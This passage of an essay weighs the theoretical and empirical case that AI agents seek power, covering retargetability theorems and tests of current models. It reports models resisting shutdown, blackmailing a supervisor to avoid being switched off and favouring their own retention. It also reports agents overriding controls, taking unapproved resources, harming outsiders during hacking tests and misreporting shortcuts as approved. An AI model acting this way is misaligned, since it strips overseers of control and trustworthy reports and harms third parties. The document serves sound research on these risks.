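| Options | Share of permutations in which helping is best |
|---|---|
| Help or rob | 1/2 |
| Help, rob, blackmail or murder | 1/4 |
| Help or commit any of 99 crimes | 1/100 |

According to the last row, he is almost certain to commit a crime, but listing more possible crimes doesn't make a person more dangerous. Thorstad argues that the same is true of a superintelligence. Even if its training and its ability to learn about morality were imperfect, it could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, and the number of other terrible things it could do would have little effect on that conclusion.

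The example works because a decent person objects to crimes in general. An AI might instead have learned about many kinds of act separately and made a few mistakes. Suppose it can consider 1,000 harmful plans and has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly judging each one excellent. It then has a 63% chance of misjudging at least one, and if it searches for the best plan, it will tend to find a plan it has misjudged. In this case, more bad options do make a bad choice more likely. How well a real AI's training generalises determines which description fits it, so the reply supports Thorstad's wider point that a count of permutations can't settle the matter.

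His comparison with people also assumes that an AI that learns what is right will come to care about it. The orthogonality thesis implies that it might not, but gives no reason to expect that it won't.

### Agents that do not choose perfectly

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal behaviour and left learned behaviour for later work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) partly extended the results to learned behaviour. They dropped the assumption that agents choose perfectly and asked only whether a different parameter setting could redirect their choices.

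Their model is a decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, θ (theta), such as a utility function. For any value of θ, the procedure has some probability of choosing an outcome from set A and some probability of choosing one from set B. It is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a way of permuting θ that always reverses a preference for A:

if P(A | θ) > P(B | θ), then P(B | φθ) > P(A | φθ)

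Here φ (phi) is the permutation, such as one that swaps the utilities of two outcomes. If *n* different permutations do this, and never turn two different settings into the same one, then within every orbit at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A. This also confirms a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that a choice leading to 500 times as many options will be better for at least 500 times as many goals.

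A simple version of Pac-Man shows how broad the result is. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| How the player chooses | Settings that favour fruit | Ties | Settings that favour the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
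| Takes the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Usually, but not always, takes the better outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always runs into the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the last player is not retargetable, because changing its utilities never changes what it does. All the others tend to survive, even the one that tries to get the worst outcome. So the argument from convergence doesn't need the strict version of the agency premise, which says that an AI always picks the best means to its ends.

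Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods will be more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores several rooms may stay for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to get a sword if we swap their values. By the same reasoning, a training method that could produce many kinds of capable agent would produce power-seeking agents for most reward settings. Turner and Tadepalli call the application to real AI speculation, and accept that their results are no cause for concern if an AI shares human interests or can't be redirected.

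The theorem counts settings, however, and does not predict which ones people will use. It also has little to do with motives. The player that picks at random survives two-thirds of the time because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, and it would not give up anything to stay alive. Being easy to redirect also makes a training method useful. A developer who can redirect an agent from a key to a sword may be able to redirect it from resisting shutdown to accepting it. If developers chose reward settings at random, most agents might seek power, but developers choose settings for the behaviour they produce.

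### Goals that fit the training

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tried to account for the fact that training shapes an AI's goals, so they aren't a random draw from all possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) considers only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level, because the agent behaves the same way for both until someone moves the coin.

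The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. It never encountered the shutdown state or any other state it can now reach during training, so we can't tell from its training how much value its goal assigns to them. Shuffling the values of these new states therefore turns one goal compatible with its training into another. Krakovna and Kramár use this fact to apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

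Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can enter a room and stay there. The room then counts for 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits, while the agent can visit the shutdown state only once. If shutdown has a reward of 8 and the room has a reward of 0.5, shutting down is worth 8 and the room is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.5 and the room is worth 80. Every compatible goal that favours shutdown has a partner like this for each suitable room. With *n* rooms,

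share of compatible goals that avoid shutdown ≥ n / (n + 1)

The share of possible goals that favour staying on is at least 50% with one room, 90% with nine and 99% with 99. A "room" can be any state that the agent can keep returning to, if the discounted visits to it add up to more than one. A more patient agent has more such states, so a larger share of its possible goals favour staying on.

The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramár list:

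- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about later rewards.
- The agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

The proof depends on the assumption about negative rewards. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1 and the room has a reward of −2, so that staying in the room is worth −20. The agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth −2 and staying in the room worth −10, so the agent still shuts down and the proof fails.

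The assumption about random choice is harder to accept because it applies the ignorance premise again to a smaller set of goals. The network that learned to add gives a reason to doubt it. Nearly all the functions compatible with its 992 examples would have failed on new problems, but training did not choose among them at random. Trained networks apply patterns from familiar cases to new ones, whereas in this model, how an agent evaluates the states it has seen has no bearing on how it evaluates the others. If developers had trained the agent to shut down on request in thousands of situations, we would expect this to influence what it did in the next one. The theorem does not cover that case because it assumes that shutdown is new to the agent.

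The result does rebut the optimistic view that good behaviour in training guarantees good goals. Many goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change, as happened in CoinRun. Some new circumstances are hard to include in training. For example, developers can simulate a chance to take over the world, but they can't safely give an AI a real one. An optimist who relies on training has to explain why its effects will carry over to that situation, and a pessimist has to explain why they won't.

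### Training that goes wrong

Most of the case for AI risk relies on Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment, not on a theorem. The premise is that training will go wrong often enough, and badly enough, for some AI systems to seek power.

Carlsmith counts an AI's behaviour as misaligned if the AI's designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the AI's objectives. An AI that loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but not misaligned. He compares misalignment to an employee who steals from the company, not one who gives a bad presentation.

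Thorstad calls the resulting case for the catastrophic pursuit claim the "argument from misalignment". Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents and that the catastrophic pursuit claim is true of them. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument requires an error large enough that the agent either catastrophically underweights people's loss of control or has another goal that quickly outweighs that concern.

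How large a training error must be to make an AI dangerous depends on what the AI stands to gain from a takeover. Suppose designers want an AI to place a weight of 10 on people keeping control, and it will take over if its gain would exceed the weight it actually places on this. If it would gain only 0.09, training must remove more than 99% of the intended weight before the AI is dangerous. If it would gain 9.5, an error of just over 5% is enough. Thorstad's demand for a large error is therefore reasonable, but the error may be in how much the AI wants something else rather than in how much it cares about people.

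Defenders give three main reasons to expect serious errors:

- **Developers may reward the wrong thing.** In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for having few visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them.
- **An AI may learn the wrong goal from the right rewards.** An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value keys for their own sake. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.
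- **Errors may be hard to find.** Researchers still can't fully interpret the inner workings of these systems, and an AI that wanted power would have reason to hide it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how training could make such an error worse. An AI with the wrong goals would behave well for as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, which would reinforce the wrong goals. After training, it could seek power more openly.

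Thorstad accepts that errors will occur but doubts they will be this large. The standard examples involve simple systems, and he expects training on a wider range of situations to leave less room for mistakes. He also thinks language models understand instructions too well to take them disastrously literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs as quickly as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

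This is good evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan, which makes Russell's story less plausible as an account of how an instruction might go wrong. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent, because a scheming model would give the same answer. The lack of catastrophic examples is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that can only collect keys could not disempower anyone, however badly its training went.

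### What a sceptic would have to grant

Instrumental convergence was attractive as an independent foundation because it was supposed to avoid begging the question by starting from almost any goal. The informal argument from misalignment lacks this advantage because it starts from misaligned goals and uses convergence only to work out what follows from them.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out an argument in which some capable AI systems first develop goals that conflict with human goals, and some of those systems then seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* likewise discusses power only after arguing that AI systems will probably have misaligned goals of broad scope. Someone who expects training to give AI systems good enough goals will therefore reject both arguments at the misalignment premise, before reaching convergence.

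Thorstad's "Nothing from nothing" therefore applies to the informal argument as well as to the theorems. Tarsney's result about interiority is an exception, but to predict how much an AI would give up or risk for power, a defender needs to know something about what it wants.

An argument can include a premise about misalignment without being circular, because experiments like the tomato experiment provide some independent support for the premise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce AI systems with alien preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that the two rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. This objection is to the evidence for the premise, so better evidence could answer it.

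Convergence also makes the misalignment premise easier to defend, because a defender no longer has to show that training is likely to produce an AI that wants to harm people. It is enough if training is likely to make some large error that leaves the AI with an open-ended goal and too little concern for people, whether the goal is about paperclips, keys or digits of pi. There are many more ways to make that kind of error than to produce an AI that wants to harm people, but how often training makes one depends on the systems that developers actually build.

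## Evidence from tests of current AI agents

AI agents can already run programs, manage files and work through long tasks, so researchers can observe whether trained systems break rules when doing so would be useful. Researchers can't test the pursuit claim directly, because it covers agents with most final goals, and nobody knows how to give an AI a randomly chosen goal or check afterwards which goal it has. But an experiment can show whether an agent takes an unwanted step, and whether it still does so when the step isn't useful.

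An unwanted act can have more than one cause. Suppose an agent is halfway through a task and disables the program that is about to switch it off.

- The agent may have worked out that it can't finish the task once it is off. The convergence argument predicts this kind of means–end reasoning.
- Its instructions may have been unclear. If its user told it to finish the task and also to allow the shutdown, it had to guess which mattered more.
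- It may have picked up a habit from human text, which is full of people, and fictional machines, who fight to stay alive.

Researchers at the University of California found AI models acting to protect other models. They considered habit as an explanation, since the models may have learned from human data an instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). Means–end reasoning would explain this behaviour only if the other model's survival helped with the task.

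What would stop the behaviour depends on which explanation is right. Clearer instructions should stop an agent that misunderstood its instructions. Making the step useless should stop an agent that took it as a means to its goal, but not one acting out of habit. Clear instructions can also stop an agent that reasons about means and cares about obeying, so these tests don't fully distinguish the explanations.

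### A shutdown in the middle of a maths task

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen leading models maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

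When a clearer prompt told these three models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that the instructions were still unclear. According to Thorstad, when they told three leading models to comply by continuing to run the command for the next problem, none resisted. None resisted even when the researchers explained that they were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one.

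This is good evidence that the tested models have no strong desire to survive for its own sake, since if they did, the threat of being wiped should have made a difference. It is much weaker evidence against means–end reasoning. The convergence argument requires only a goal that shutdown would frustrate, not a survival instinct. A model that has to finish some problems therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, unless it knows that shutdown takes priority.

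A defender can therefore count the original result as a small case of convergence, because an ordinary task was enough to make models resist. A critic can answer that a clear request stopped them, so they must prioritize following instructions over finishing the task. Both are right about this experiment, but they disagree about later systems, particularly about whether an AI's goals will still come from instructions that people can rewrite or training will leave it with aims that no instruction overrides.

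Thorstad accepts that the experiment gives some reason to expect future systems to resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that it gives reason to expect resistance when an AI's actions would cause an existential catastrophe, because the evidence comes from one maths task in one study, the task involved no significant harm, and better instructions removed the behaviour in the follow-up. He adds that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. This last point understates the result, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time until someone told them not to, and an operator may not think to give that instruction in advance.

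### Office work with a tempting shortcut

Some tests are so dramatic that a model might treat them as fiction. In one test that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 could read invented emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A model could produce this threat by reasoning about how to survive, or by continuing what looks like the plot of a thriller.

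*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by giving agents ordinary computer work. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get an audit of a token ledger to pass | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve |
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Take credits from another team without the finance department's approval |
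| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a privileged account that nobody assigned to the agent |
| Continue a software release during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save an AI training run before a cost-control system ends it | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
| Submit analyses before a virtual machine closes down | Tamper with the controls that close it |
| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

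Some of these shortcuts involve resisting shutdown or acquiring resources. The researchers included others for comparison, so the results are evidence partly about instrumental convergence and partly about rule-breaking in general.

The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times for each of ten models, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the main scores didn't depend on the agent's explanations. After correcting two scores by hand, the researchers found that agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these cases (66.3%), taking the shortcut in about 17% of their runs. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of theirs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three tasks (the budget, the software release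 and the virtual machine) accounted for 84.9% of the cases.

The table shows how the eight versions compare, with counts worked out from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version | Rule about the shortcut | Cases in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| Monitored | Forbidden | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague rules | Unclear | 14 | 6.7% |
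| Critical task | Forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical task with existential framing | Forbidden | 3 | 1.4% |
| Useful shortcut with permission | Permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| Useless shortcut with permission | Permitted | 1 | 0.5% |
| No working official route | Forbidden | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall rate of 5.1% therefore combines very different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the agent had permission to take the shortcut. Agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2%) when the rules clearly forbade it and the official route worked.

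Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This fits the earlier calculation about bids for power, in which an agent that gains less by leaving things alone will act at a lower chance of success. Agents still did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs. In one budget run, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and needed the finance department's approval. In the same situation, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

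Telling agents that the task was critical made no difference, but this is little evidence against means–end reasoning. The official route worked in those versions, and agents completed 98.9% of tasks when it did, so the shortcut could add almost nothing to the chance of success, however much success mattered. A better test would raise the stakes while blocking the official route, and none of the eight versions did both.

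### Useful and useless shortcuts

The most direct evidence on convergence comes from comparing the two versions in which agents had permission to take the shortcut. The shortcut helped with the task in one version but not in the other. Confusion about the rules, or a fixed habit of grabbing resources or avoiding shutdown, would affect both versions equally, so only an agent that responds to usefulness should behave differently between them. Agents took the shortcut in 17 cases when it was useful and in 1 when it was not, a drop of 7.6 percentage points.

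This is the best evidence so far that usefulness itself affects what these agents do, but its scope is narrow. An agent that uses a permitted tool only when it helps is doing its job well, so the comparison can't show how much an agent would sacrifice or which rules it would break. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also point out that instrumental behaviour within a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. The agents worked on seven assignments, but they may have had the same underlying aim in each, which was to complete whatever the user asked for. Agents that had learned a habit from people could also show this pattern, since people mostly take shortcuts that help.

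Records of the runs add some support for means–end reasoning. Three AI models reviewed the 86 cases, and after further checks the researchers judged 83 to be real shortcuts in pursuit of the task. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the relevant rule or limit. Some agents then misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". The researchers do not treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception and found no sign of coherent long-term planning against users.

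Simple measures reduced the behaviour in a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a specific statement of the rule and an approved way to report being stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more than Gemini 3 Flash. Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation for some of the remaining cases, because the agent referred to the rule and broke it anyway. In one of them, it overrode the maintenance controls, finished the release and then restored the original setting.

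### Models that judge their own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each of their 1,000 scenarios lists both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the new system's average score is up to 5 percentage points higher. Each model judges every scenario twice, once in the role of the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it favours its assigned system both times.

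The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. When playing the current system, models often cited switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

These rates are much higher than those in *Instrumental Choices*, but here a model only has to give an opinion, which requires no sacrifice and breaks no rule. Role-playing might also produce the reversal, since a model that always argued for its assigned role, as a barrister argues for a client, would score 100%. Migliarini and colleagues checked this by asking models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. These verdicts generally agreed with those that models gave as the replacement, so the reversal came mainly from the answers they gave as the current system, which favoured keeping it. This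 makes it less likely that the models were simply arguing equally for either role, although a model could still be playing the familiar character of a machine that fears replacement.

It is also unclear whether instrumental convergence predicts this bias. An agent that wanted the organisation's work done well would have reason to welcome a better successor with the same aim, just as Bostrom's self-copying software does not need any one copy. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have strengthened it, but more reasoning usually weakened it. The small model Qwen3-8B, for example, had a rate of 85.6% with its reasoning mode off and 41.6% with it on.

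One difficulty is that reasoning may help a model recognise a test. Telling a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered it to 16.7%. The second drop could reflect goal preservation, since a fine-tuned version is more likely to share the model's aims, or something more like human loyalty to one's own group.

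A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement either. When the researchers used real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Developers can evidently train models to accept replacement, perhaps too readily. Rates also varied widely among models of similar ability, which is hard to explain if self-preservation follows from intelligence and a goal alone.

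### Incidents during security tests

In 2026 AI agents also affected real people and companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

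The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar test in which it deliberately gave the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. The behaviour therefore doesn't seem to be explained by a mistaken belief that nobody real was involved.

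These agents harmed outsiders because doing so helped with a task, not because they wanted to cause harm. The conflict premise describes the same behavior on a far larger scale. But the testers had asked the models to break into computer systems and had switched off the usual safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents would harm outsiders in ordinary work.

People have interpreted another incident, involving agents that OpenAI was testing, very differently. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a set of lectures, he says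 that two main elements were missing: the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The catastrophic pursuit claim depends most on that ambition.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He bases this on how models are trained, not on a random draw of goals. Current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes the opposite view of the same incident and finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It accepts that they broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The sceptics may be right about volition, but an agent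 doesn't need desires of its own to reason that an unwanted step would help with its task.

### Low risk and limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without anyone knowing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that the report's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on what Anthropic had written.

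The limited ability of current models is reassuring only until they become more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more access to private data, METR also judged that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research and development.

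Current agents' lack of ability also limits what we can learn from their good behaviour. No experiment has given an AI a real opportunity to disempower humanity, and the tests that come closest involve a few hundred credits, a maths quiz or a software release. In such tests, an agent that would try to take power only if it had a good chance of success behaves just like one that would never try.
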